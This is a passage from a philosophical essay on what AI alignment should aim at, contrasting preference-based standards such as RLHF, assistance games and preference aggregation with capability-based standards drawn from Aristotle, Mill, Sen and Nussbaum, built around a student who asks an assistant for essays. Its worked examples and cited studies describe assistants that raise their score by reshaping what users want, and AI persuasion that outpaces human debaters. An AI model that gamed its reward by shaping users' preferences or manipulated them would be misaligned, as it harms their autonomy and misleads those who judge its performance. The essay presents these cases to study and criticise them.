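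The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose the assistant thinks it 70% likely that the student just wants the essay, which would then be worth 1 to her. If she wants to learn to write it instead, the essay is worth −2 and an outline is worth 1. Writing the essay immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. Asking first subtracts 0.05 because it bothers her, but the assistant can then give her the right reply, so the expected value is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. An assistant that was certain she wanted the essay would have no reason to ask. Russell argues that an uncertain machine would also ask permission and let people switch it off, since reaching for the switch is evidence that they dislike what it is doing.

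Ordinary RLHF gives an assistant little reason to behave this way. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that training an assistant to produce single replies that people rate highly discourages it from asking clarifying questions, and it proposes assistance games as a replacement for RLHF. It tests them in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing what the person is trying to build, which is still far from what a chatbot does.

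Russell's machine defers to people only while it is unsure, so its safety depends on drawing the right conclusions from what they do.

### Preferences and mistakes

People act on their preferences imperfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine with perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour could work out both what she wants and the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. They model a person as a reward function, which contains what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. The machine has to infer both from her actions alone.

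It cannot, because for any behaviour and any reward function there is some planner that connects them. At least three explanations fit the student's weekly request:

- She wants full essays and is good at getting what she wants.
- She hates full essays and reliably does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She wants nothing at all and asks out of fixed habit.

More observation doesn't help, since all three predict exactly the same behaviour in every situation. If the machine picks the wrong one, the damage can be severe. Whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

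Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not solve this problem. Putting a minus sign in front of both parts of a sensible pair produces its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. The explanation people would accept as sensible is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe real human biases in detail. For example, a correct account of the planner would have to include the results of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine.

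The impossibility of a unique answer has been proved, but the claim about complexity is a conjecture, and the argument about minus signs assumes a reasonable choice of language for measuring simplicity. Still, few people would want to rely on an alignment method that works only if the conjecture or the assumption is wrong.

Asking the student what she wants is the best available way to find out. But her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that she tries to answer truthfully and mostly succeeds. One such assumption in the Bradley–Terry model is that raters tend to pick what they prefer and that their errors are random.

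Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who otherwise criticize preferentism, offer a better assumption called resource rationality, which explains many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and attention. A machine built on this assumption would give less weight to a choice the student made at midnight before a deadline than to one she had thought about for a week, rather than treating her as perverse.

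Armstrong and Mindermann would probably welcome this. They conclude that machines need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, and they hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will suffice. People can tell what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Preferences can still be the standard despite this result, but using them means more than recording people's choices, because someone has to decide which of the student's choices count as mistakes.

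### What a ranking leaves out

Even if the machine has the student's ranking right and she does prefer the full essay, the ranking doesn't contain her reasons. She might prefer it because it is due tomorrow, because she finds outlines condescending, or because she has stopped believing she can write. These reasons lead to different predictions about what she would want during the holidays, or from a tutor who had time for her.

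Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so an assistant that learns only the preferences will often misjudge new situations. "Better" is a thin concept, which approves of something without describing it. Most values are thick concepts, which describe features of the world and evaluate them at once. Li (2026) gives "cruel" and "honest" as examples in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. To judge whether a reply is helpful, one has to work out what the person is trying to achieve and whether the reply brings her closer to it. Changing a few words in the reply can change that judgment.

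A preferentist can answer that a reward model receives the text of both replies, so it may pick up the features that drive people's choices. Developers can also ask for separate ratings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of this, since language models appear to learn a good deal about how people use evaluative words. But they object that adding up the ratings still hides why one value outweighed another. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps instead, in which a person evaluates the options under each of her values, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides.

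They also help explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Developers usually ask raters which reply follows the instructions better or is less harmful, rather than which one they want for themselves. Raters then judge the replies by that criterion, so their choices are evidence about a norm for assistants. If the people who rated the student's two replies had been asked which one a good tutor would send, the 70% might well have become 30% without any change in their preferences. Some of the success that preferentists credit to preferences is therefore due to the wording of the question.

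### Values on more than one scale

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires complete preferences, but people sometimes face options that they cannot rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom. She may have no preference because the options differ in ways that she cannot put on one scale. Yet she may not be indifferent either, since an extra hundred dollars would settle the choice if she were, and here it wouldn't.

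Experiments provide evidence of such gaps. Li cites two decision experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. A comparison form hides these gaps if it makes every rater pick a side, because raters who cannot decide then split evenly, just as raters who don't care do.

The traditional defence of completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose the would-be emigrant holds a place in the democracy. Someone offers to swap it for a place in the rich country, and she accepts because she doesn't rank her current place higher. He then offers her the original place back with a thousand dollars less in savings, and she accepts for the same reason. She is back where she started, but a thousand dollars poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following recent work in decision theory, answer that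 she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. This rule doesn't require her to fill the gaps in her preferences, so incomplete preferences are not irrational.

This also bears on Russell's proposal, assistance games. *The Specification Trap* (2025) credits them with deferring to human correction, but objects that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether she has one. If some of her values don't fit on one scale, she has no such function, but the machine may still settle on one.

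Preferentists have two good replies. They can keep preferences but give up the single scale, for instance by giving each option a range of utilities or a separate score for each value. They can also point out that people routinely put their values on one scale when the stakes are small. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single reward is often good enough for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip and solving mathematics homework.

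Homework is on that list, but as a case of weighing correctness against length in a single answer. Each week the student can weigh a polished essay against two hours of her evening without much trouble. Over a whole degree, she has to weigh good grades against becoming someone who can write, which looks more like the emigrant's choice. An assistant can match her preferences every week and still make the wrong trade-off for the degree as a whole.

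### Adding people together

Preferentists want an assistant with many users to satisfy those users' preferences in aggregate. The best theoretical argument for this comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the users and the assistant all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that the users share the same beliefs, and that the assistant prefers one outcome to another whenever every user does. Harsanyi proved that the assistant's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the users' utility functions. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Each user's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so choosing the weights means deciding how much one user's satisfaction counts against another's, and records of people's choices don't contain that information.

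Standard RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for one set of rewards plus random error. As Jha and colleagues complain, it therefore largely treats disagreement as noise to average away. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the outcome matches a known voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks each reply by how often, on average, people prefer it to each of the alternatives.

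This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose the assistant could also send a list of questions for the student to answer, and 60% of the raters rank the essay first, the outline second and the questions last. The other 40% rank the outline first, the questions second and the essay last.

| Reply | Preferred to the essay | Preferred to the outline | Preferred to the questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
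| Essay | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Outline | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Questions | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The outline gets the highest reward, although 60% of the raters prefer the essay to it. That may be a decent compromise, because nobody ranks the outline last. But no one chose the rule that produces it, and the essay would have won if the questions hadn't been on the list. Raters can also get the result they want by lying. If the essay's supporters falsely rank the outline last, the outline's average drops to 40% and the essay wins with 60%.

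A second problem is that comparisons record which reply people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning it is then worth 3.2 units per user on average, but it loses four out of five comparisons. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which seriously disadvantages the pupils who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

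Their own remedy still uses preferences but doesn't assume that raters agree. A distributional reward model gives each reply a range of scores instead of one, and a wide range indicates that something missing from the data, such as a rater's income, is affecting the ratings. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which. The model detected the conflict. When they used the low end of the range as the score, the model scored a harmful reply above a safe one in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. It was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

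So a preferentist can find out where people disagree, but must still decide what to do about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to intense preferences would help the low-income pupils but could also give fanatics control. An assistant can often avoid the issue by giving different users different replies, as with essays and outlines, but not when one person's preference concerns another. The student's classmates, whose grades may depend on hers, have no say in what the assistant writes for her.

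### Preferences that adapt

The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argued that satisfying a preference formed this way does little to justify the arrangement that produced it. He distinguished the fox from someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, because the fox doesn't notice his preference changing.

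Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty and oppression, where low expectations can make a bad situation look acceptable in a survey. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who showed no anger until they learned from a government programme that they were entitled to better. Both took such cases as a reason to look at people's capabilities as well as their stated wants.

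Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why preferences that adapt to poor or addictive conditions are a particular problem for alignment. If a person's preferences change because she has learned something, a machine can aim for the better-informed ones, but an adapted preference is no better informed than the one it replaced. An AI assistant can also be part of the conditions that preferences adapt to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that a standard based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

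Suppose students use the assistant for a year, write less, and lose confidence, so that 85% now prefer the full essay. When the company collects new ratings, the reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.73. With the same penalty and even starting split, the share of full essays rises from 84% to 97%. The company cannot tell from this data whether the students lost confidence or the assistant's essays got better.

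Critics are right that this argument, used carelessly, would dismiss too many preferences, because everyone's preferences adapt. A woman who gives up on becoming a jockey because she is too tall, and comes to love rowing, has not been harmed. Telling poor people that their wants don't count because they are poor is also insulting and has an ugly history.

Preferentists also have a better reply. The women in Nussbaum's example had stopped expecting clean water, but it is hard to believe they would have chosen dirty water if offered both. Adaptation may often change what people ask for without changing how they would rank the full set of options. If so, the problem is that the form offers too few options. The student was asked to compare an essay with an outline, but not to compare getting a good essay every week with being able to write one. That would be a better question, although whoever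 adds it to the form has already decided that her ability to write is worth asking about. It also wouldn't work for a student who no longer believes she could learn. Preferentists would then have to appeal to what she would want under better conditions, which is not a preference she has.

### The preferred essay

Under the preference standard as developers usually apply it, the assistant should write the essay, because the student asked for it and rates it above the outline, and most raters agree. Under Russell's version, the assistant would ask what she wanted before writing, at least the first time. If she replied that she only wanted to hand something in, it would write the essay that week and, as its uncertainty shrank, every week after that without asking.

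Laukkonen and colleagues object that users may prefer rapid answers to true understanding, in which case their preferences diverge from their well-being. This describes the student well if she wants to understand her subject. But then she also has a preference about what she gets out of her degree, which conflicts with her preference about this week's essay. The preference standard takes account of the conflict once she mentions it, but can resolve it only by asking which she prefers overall. If she is asked on a Sunday night with the essay due on Monday, she will probably put the essay first.

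Even so, she can change what the assistant does by stating a preference, which she could not do under the engagement standard. If she says that she would rather have the outline, the assistant should send it, even if the company loses her weekly visits as a result. She has not said this so far, so the assistant writes the essay.

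## Repairs to the preference standard

Preferentists know that people want some things out of ignorance, haste or low expectations. Researchers have proposed four main corrections, some of which treat preferences only as evidence of something else rather than as the target.

| Repair | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised preferences | a person's present wants, plus the facts she lacks | what she would want if she were informed and thought carefully | someone can work this out, and knows what careful thought is |
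| Values gathered as reasons | interviews about what people attend to when they choose | a map of which values people judge wiser in which situations | people can recognise a gain in wisdom |
| Norms for a role | the judgements of everyone the system affects | rules of conduct for an assistant, a tutor or a self-driving car | these people could agree on fair terms |
| Rules for changing preferences | a forecast of how the system will change a person | limits on the changes it may cause | someone can tell acceptable influence from manipulation |

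### What she would want if she knew more

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, wanted to count people's true preferences rather than the ones their behaviour shows. In 1977 he defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy or malice from the social total, even if they met this definition.

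Peter Railton saw that a fully informed person has different needs from an uninformed one. A fully informed version of the student would already know everything her course could teach her, so she would gain nothing from writing the essay herself. Railton therefore treated the informed version as an adviser who shares the actual person's concerns, and asked what she would want the actual person to want. In his 1986 example, a sick, dehydrated traveller craves milk, which is hard to digest. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead.

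The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that someone who fully grasped every life open to her might be so changed that her advice would lose its authority. A system could rely on less than full information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest it could model people as reasoners with limited time and infer what they would come to want if they thought harder.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they converge. Programmers would not have to build in their own generation's values, moral errors included, because the AI would follow the values people would reach on reflection.

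*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* objects that it is unclear how an AI would do this. The proposal treats people as black boxes whose wishes the machine must simulate, so nobody could check whether the simulation was right. It also requires those wishes to converge, which is a strong condition. If, on reflection, half of humanity would judge the student's weekly essay harmless and the other half would judge it a waste of her education, the machine would have no shared wish to follow.

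### Asking people for their reasons

In the same paper, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman propose asking people directly about their values rather than their preferences. They define a value as something a person attends to when choosing, and not merely as a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second check reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

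They tested the idea on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and the third is a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The procedure then had four steps:

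1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked the participant what an AI should consider when answering. If she replied with a slogan, it asked about choices she had made herself, or about someone she admired.
2. The chatbot condensed her answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which she could edit.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one card's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser.
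4. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, for that kind of situation.

The result is a moral graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which each item passes most of its score along its arrows. Suppose people judge it wiser to give the student a clear structure than simply to relieve her stress, and wiser still to help her find her own words. If each arrow counts equally, PageRank with its usual settings gives relieving her stress 18% of the total score, giving her a clear structure 34%, and helping her find her own words 47%. The last value wins even if few participants read the story about it, because it receives most of the score of the value it improves on.

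Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this would bring expertise to the top without anyone appointing experts. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they stated most often, in 22% of these conversations, was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it covers one value on one question, stated by about 13 people.

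About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed each participant their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair.

The judgements of wisdom are less secure. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people. They could have measured how much of the agreement came from the storytelling by showing other participants the same moves in reverse. Participants also endorsed values from the other two questions (38.3%) about as often as values from their own (38.2%). The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but the cards may be broad enough to suit almost any question. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so the paper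 contains no evidence that an assistant built this way would behave better.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, place the moral graph in a wider family that they call thick models of value. A thick model restricts what can count as a value without settling which values are right, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. They describe four kinds of restriction:

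- **Format:** a value must matter to people for its own sake, which excludes getting rich as a mere means.
- **Practice:** it must come from situations in which people rely on it, which excludes slogans and passing trends.
- **Function:** it must do some lasting job, as honesty does by remaining useful across many people and situations.
- **Improvement:** it must correct or balance an earlier value, as respect for a listener can show when honesty should come before tact.

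They contrast this with giving a model written principles and trusting it to interpret them. In their example, which is close to the student's case, a model instructed to "be helpful to users" is asked for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing may help her learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. The instruction fits all three responses, so the model may respond inconsistently. A thick model would record how helpfulness relates to learning and honesty in that setting, and a developer could inspect the record when something went wrong. But by their own account, this work is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

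### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with the norms of its job instead of any person's preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road even if its passenger would prefer otherwise. A good general-purpose assistant, in their account, does not presume to know what someone wants. When a person faces a hard choice between options she cannot compare, it helps her understand the choice without claiming to know which option is better. It can put her values ahead of her immediate request, leaves room for those values to change, and does not help her harm others.

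The people a system affects should agree on these norms. In the student's case, they include her classmates and teachers, who had no say under the preference standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on contractualism, the family of moral theories in which a rule is justified if nobody could reasonably reject it. They expect people to agree on rules of conduct more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. When a system has little effect on anyone but its user, agreement may not be necessary, because people who disagree can each use their own system.

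Where people have not agreed on norms, developers could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. Someone then has to imagine that negotiation, and this will usually be the company that sells the assistant. The assistant's role is also unsettled. Both a tutor and a ghostwriter assist a student, but only the ghostwriter would write her essay every week. People have had centuries to work out what a good tutor does and only a few years to do the same for a chatbot. The student and her university would probably describe the chatbot's role differently.

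### When the system changes the person

All three repairs start from what people want or judge at some point, and the assistant may already have influenced that. If the student has relied on an assistant for years, it may have shaped the present wishes her idealised ones are based on, her answers in an interview about values, and her view of what a good assistant does.

Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot represent this problem, because the system's actions can change the world but not the reward function that scores the results. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the reward function is part of the world, so the system's actions can change it too. *Constructive Alignment* summarises and builds on this model.

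Suppose the student begins a ten-week term wanting to learn to write. Guidance is worth 6 to her each week, and a finished essay is worth −2 because it defeats her purpose. But a single finished essay is enough to change her mind. From then on an essay is worth 10 to her, and guidance −2 because it wastes her time. Guidance leaves her wishes as they were. The totals for the term depend on whose preferences count:

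| Preferences that count | Guidance every week | Essay every week | Methods that lean this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | 60 | 88 | recommender systems |
| Those she had at the start | 60 | −20 | inverse reinforcement learning |
| Those she has at the end | 60 | 100 | RLHF |

The last column follows Carroll and colleagues' analysis, as reported in *Constructive Alignment*. Each familiar method favours one moment in a person's life, usually one its designers didn't choose. On two of the three counts, the assistant scores highest by changing her. It gets the maximum score from the second week on, although its essays haven't improved. If it could make her delight in a blank page, it would score just as well without writing anything.

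She wanted one thing and now wants another, so there is no mistake for more information to correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider adding up the preferences of all her past, present and future selves, but someone would have to decide how much each self counts. Carroll and colleagues examine a more cautious rule, which permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences involved. Both policies fail in the student's case, because her later self would give a term of guidance −20 and her earlier self gives a term of essays −20. Only doing nothing passes, and *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would often have this result.

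### How far current systems can move people

The example assumes that an assistant can change what someone wants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used four preregistered experiments with almost 19,000 conversations to measure how far current systems can shift people's opinions.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the ten proposals and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool.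 The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

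The AI systems thus moved people by about 13 or 14 points. Of the participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children.

The researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, which an ordinary assistant is not supposed to do. Participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so the ratings do not show whether the change lasted. An opinion about a policy also differs from a want, although the donations are closer to one. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned from ratings alone to change what users wanted, but those users were simulated. Together, the two sets of experiments make it plausible that training on ratings could change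 what real users want, but neither demonstrates it.

It is harder to say whether the participants were manipulated. The AI systems were instructed to persuade by providing information, and their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Someone who changes her mind because she has learned relevant facts has been helped to think, unlike someone who gives way because claims arrive faster than she can weigh them. Both can move the same number of points on the scale, so comparing people's preferences before and after doesn't show which happened.

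### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from early 2026, tries to draw this line. It accepts that any system people use for long will change what they want. It describes a person as having several layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals to her identity and values. The system may pursue its best estimate of her well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

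| Constraint | Requirement | In the student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | the system does not set a person's layers of preference against each other too much | its help with this week's deadline does not undermine her aim of becoming a writer |
| Reflective endorsement | she does not regret the course of events when she looks back | she is content at the end of the degree with how she got through it |
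| Bounded influence | her preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone | a few weeks of use do not turn an eager writer into a reluctant one |
| Epistemic integrity | her factual beliefs do not become less accurate | she does not come to believe, wrongly, that she cannot learn to write |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | the less the system knows about her aims, the more it protects her future options | it avoids making her dependent while it is unsure what she wants from the course |

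The constraints have to be used together. The student who came to want only essays looks back on her term with satisfaction, so the assistant that changed her would pass a test of reflective endorsement alone. Bounded influence is meant to rule this out by comparing her preferences with those she would have had under some baseline policy, and capping both the total difference and the change at each step.

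Whether an assistant stays within a limit on preference change depends on the baseline. The students who lost confidence after a year with the assistant went from 70% in favour of full essays to 85%, a shift of 15 points if they would otherwise have stayed the same. If the right comparison is a human tutor, under whom only 55% would still prefer the essay, the assistant has moved them by 30 points. With a limit of 20 points, the assistant passes on the first comparison and fails on the second. *Constructive Alignment* mentions a human tutor as a possible baseline for education. It also concedes that comparing a system with no intervention works badly where a person's life is already heading towards something harmful, such as addiction. In that case, the limit would restrict how far the system could steer the person away from addiction.

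The paper presents all this as a sketch. It leaves open how to measure a layer of preference and how large each limit should be, and it reports no experiments. Its objective is also no longer purely preferentist, since it counts "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as part of a person's well-being alongside her satisfaction.

### Where good judgement comes from

Edelman and colleagues argue that people who correct preferences always bring in a norm from outside those preferences. Economists who disregard choices made under addiction must first decide what addiction is, which they cannot learn from a list of someone's choices. The four repairs fit this pattern well. Harsanyi needed an idea of careful reasoning, and he also needed a reason other than missing information to exclude sadism, since a sadist may know all the facts. The moral graph depends on participants' sense of what is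 wiser, and contractualism depends on what it is reasonable to reject. *Constructive Alignment* says that its approach is incomplete until someone decides which changes in a person count as improvements.

A preferentist can accept all of this and still deny that the norm comes from outside people's preferences, by defining good judgement as whatever people would themselves endorse as good judgement. Yudkowsky built this into his proposal, in which the machine extrapolates people's wishes as they would want them extrapolated. In the moral graph, the participants themselves decide what is wiser. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a fair rule might give the copyright holders a veto. One could defend the veto by an independent principle of respect for persons, or simply as a policy that everyone would prefer on reflection.

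This is a strong reply, because there is little reason to govern people's lives by a standard that nobody would endorse even on reflection. But endorsement does not always settle the matter. The student who wants to learn to write and the student she becomes after a term of receiving finished essays would each endorse the reasoning behind her own view of her education. We need some other way to decide between the two views, and appealing to what she would endorse "without manipulation" assumes that we can already recognise manipulation.

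The preferentist's best option is to ask the student what influence she accepts before it begins. At the start of term she could tell the assistant that it may correct and argue with her but not flatter her, and that it should object if she asks for a third finished essay. An adult with settled views could do this well, and she would be setting the limits herself. The method works less well for a child, or for someone who has grown up with such assistants and has no preferences that predate their influence. It would also rule out some good influences. A literature course can give a student a taste for books she would have refused to read beforehand, and few graduates regret the change.

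Even where the preferentist's answer works, it depends on certain human faculties. A person's endorsement is good evidence only if she understood what she was agreeing to, could have doubted it and could have said no. If an assistant slowly takes over her checking and doubting, she will become easier to satisfy and her approval will be weaker evidence. A preferentist therefore has reason to protect these faculties even when people would rather not use them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results modestly support this. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

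This only partly supports a capacity standard. It gives a preferentist a reason to protect the student's judgement and doubt, because they make her preferences trustworthy, but no reason yet to protect her ability to write. If the student, well informed and under no pressure, decides she has better things to do with her life and gives up the skill, the preferentist has no objection to an assistant that helps her. A defender of the capacity standard has to explain why the loss might still matter.

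## Human capacities as the standard

A defender of the capacity standard must hold that using certain human capacities matters regardless of what people want. Otherwise, they couldn't call it a loss when a student knowingly gives up writing and never regrets it. Aristotle gave the classic argument for this view in the fourth century BC.

### Aristotle and Mill

In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains the human good by comparison with crafts. A flute player's function is to play the flute, so a good flute player is one who plays well. If human beings as such also have a characteristic function, then living well consists in performing it well. Aristotle identifies this function by elimination. Plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive, so none of these activities is peculiar to humans. That leaves activity guided by reason, and the human good is to do this excellently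 over a complete life.

Critics have attacked both steps. A flute player has a job because people want music, and it is unclear what would give humanity a job. The process of elimination also leaves too many traits. Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that humans are also unusual in ruining their environment and killing things for fun. Language models add a new difficulty, because if machines reason too, reasoning is no longer unique to humans. Boyd, in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, observes that chatbots cast doubt on people's privileged status as the animals that use language and tools.

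A capacity standard does not need this step, because an activity can be good for people without being distinctively human. Swimming is good for people even though fish do it better. Aristotle's emphasis on activity is more useful. He writes that the crown at the Olympic games goes to those who compete, however strong the spectators may be. On this view, someone who could write but never does is missing something.

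John Stuart Mill reached a similar view without claiming that humans have a function. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), he claims that people exercise perception, judgement, feeling and even moral preference "only in making a choice". Someone who follows custom makes no choice, so she gets no practice in recognising or wanting what is best. Mill says these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He adds that a way of life that suits one person can stunt another, so people have to try things to find out what suits them.

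The claim about choice is false if taken literally, because a spectator at a trial can judge the evidence carefully without deciding the verdict. The student also chooses when she asks for an essay, and again when she compares it with an outline. But by her fortieth request she is hardly choosing, because asking has become a custom of the kind Mill had in mind.

Mill imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, try cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing even the imperfect people of his day with them would be a considerable loss. He granted that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using her own faculties, but he questioned what she would be worth as a human being. A preferentist can reply that she is content and unharmed, and Mill has no further argument that would persuade someone who thinks that is enough.

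### From faculties to capabilities

In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", the economist Amartya Sen asked what people who believe in equality should try to equalise. Equal incomes leave a disabled person worse off if she needs more money to get around. Equal satisfaction can hide the deprivation of people who have learned to be cheerful with very little. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

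Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, explain the idea with a standard example. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, so they have the same functioning, but their lives are very different because only the one who fasts could eat. An assessment that records only what people do will miss this difference.

Martha Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are innate powers, and internal capabilities are the traits and abilities that people develop from them. Combined capabilities are real opportunities, which exist when a person has the ability and her surroundings let her use it. Her internal capabilities are roughly what a capacity standard calls faculties. She also lists ten central capabilities that every government should secure:

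- life of a normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from violence
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including attachments to people and things
- practical reason, or forming a view of the good and planning one's life by it
- affiliation with other people
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Judgement and doubt belong mostly to practical reason, and care mostly to emotions and affiliation. Memory has no entry of its own, although thought and planning require it.

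Ratti and Graves emphasise that Nussbaum presents this list as a moral claim about what a life with dignity requires and doesn't derive it from a theory of human nature. She therefore avoids the problems of Aristotle's function argument, but people who disagree about dignity can also disagree about the list.

The student's writing shows how faculty, capability and functioning differ:

| The student | Faculty: can she work out an argument and write it down? | Capability: could she really do so this week? | Functioning: does she? |
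|---|---|---|---|
| writes the essay herself | yes | yes | yes |
| has a free evening but asks the assistant | yes | yes | no |
| works nights all week and asks the assistant | yes | no | no |
| never learned how and asks the assistant | no | no | no |

The company receives the same request in the last three cases. The student with a free evening loses some practice. The one on night shifts gets help with something she couldn't have managed, though an extension might have helped her more. The one who never learned gets an essay that hides her problem from her teacher.

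Writing also differs from eating because people can lose the ability through disuse. A person can still eat after fasting for a week, but a student who hasn't written for three years may no longer be able to write well. An assistant could therefore move her from the second case in the table to the fourth, even though she was free to write throughout. Nussbaum allows for this with children, whom a state may require to attend school because their adult capabilities depend on it. For adults, she wants to protect the opportunity and let them decide whether to use it. A developer who adopts her view still has to look at what people do over time, because people who lose a faculty also lose the opportunity to use it.

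### Does valuing require these faculties?

Another argument for the standard is that, if people need certain faculties to value anything, an AI system that weakens those faculties damages the values it was supposed to align with. The faculties usually proposed are memory, judgement, doubt and care.

Memory is the capacity to retain what one has learned, experienced and undertaken, and to use it in the present. Boyd contrasts this with the view of memory as data retrieval, which treats forgetting as a storage error that better devices can fix. In an older view that goes back to Augustine, people use memory to interpret what they have learned and combine it into a sense of self, which they need in order to plan. Values seem to depend on memory because they last over time. For example, someone who promises to visit a friend every Sunday but has forgotten both the promise and the friend by Monday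 no longer has a commitment to honour.

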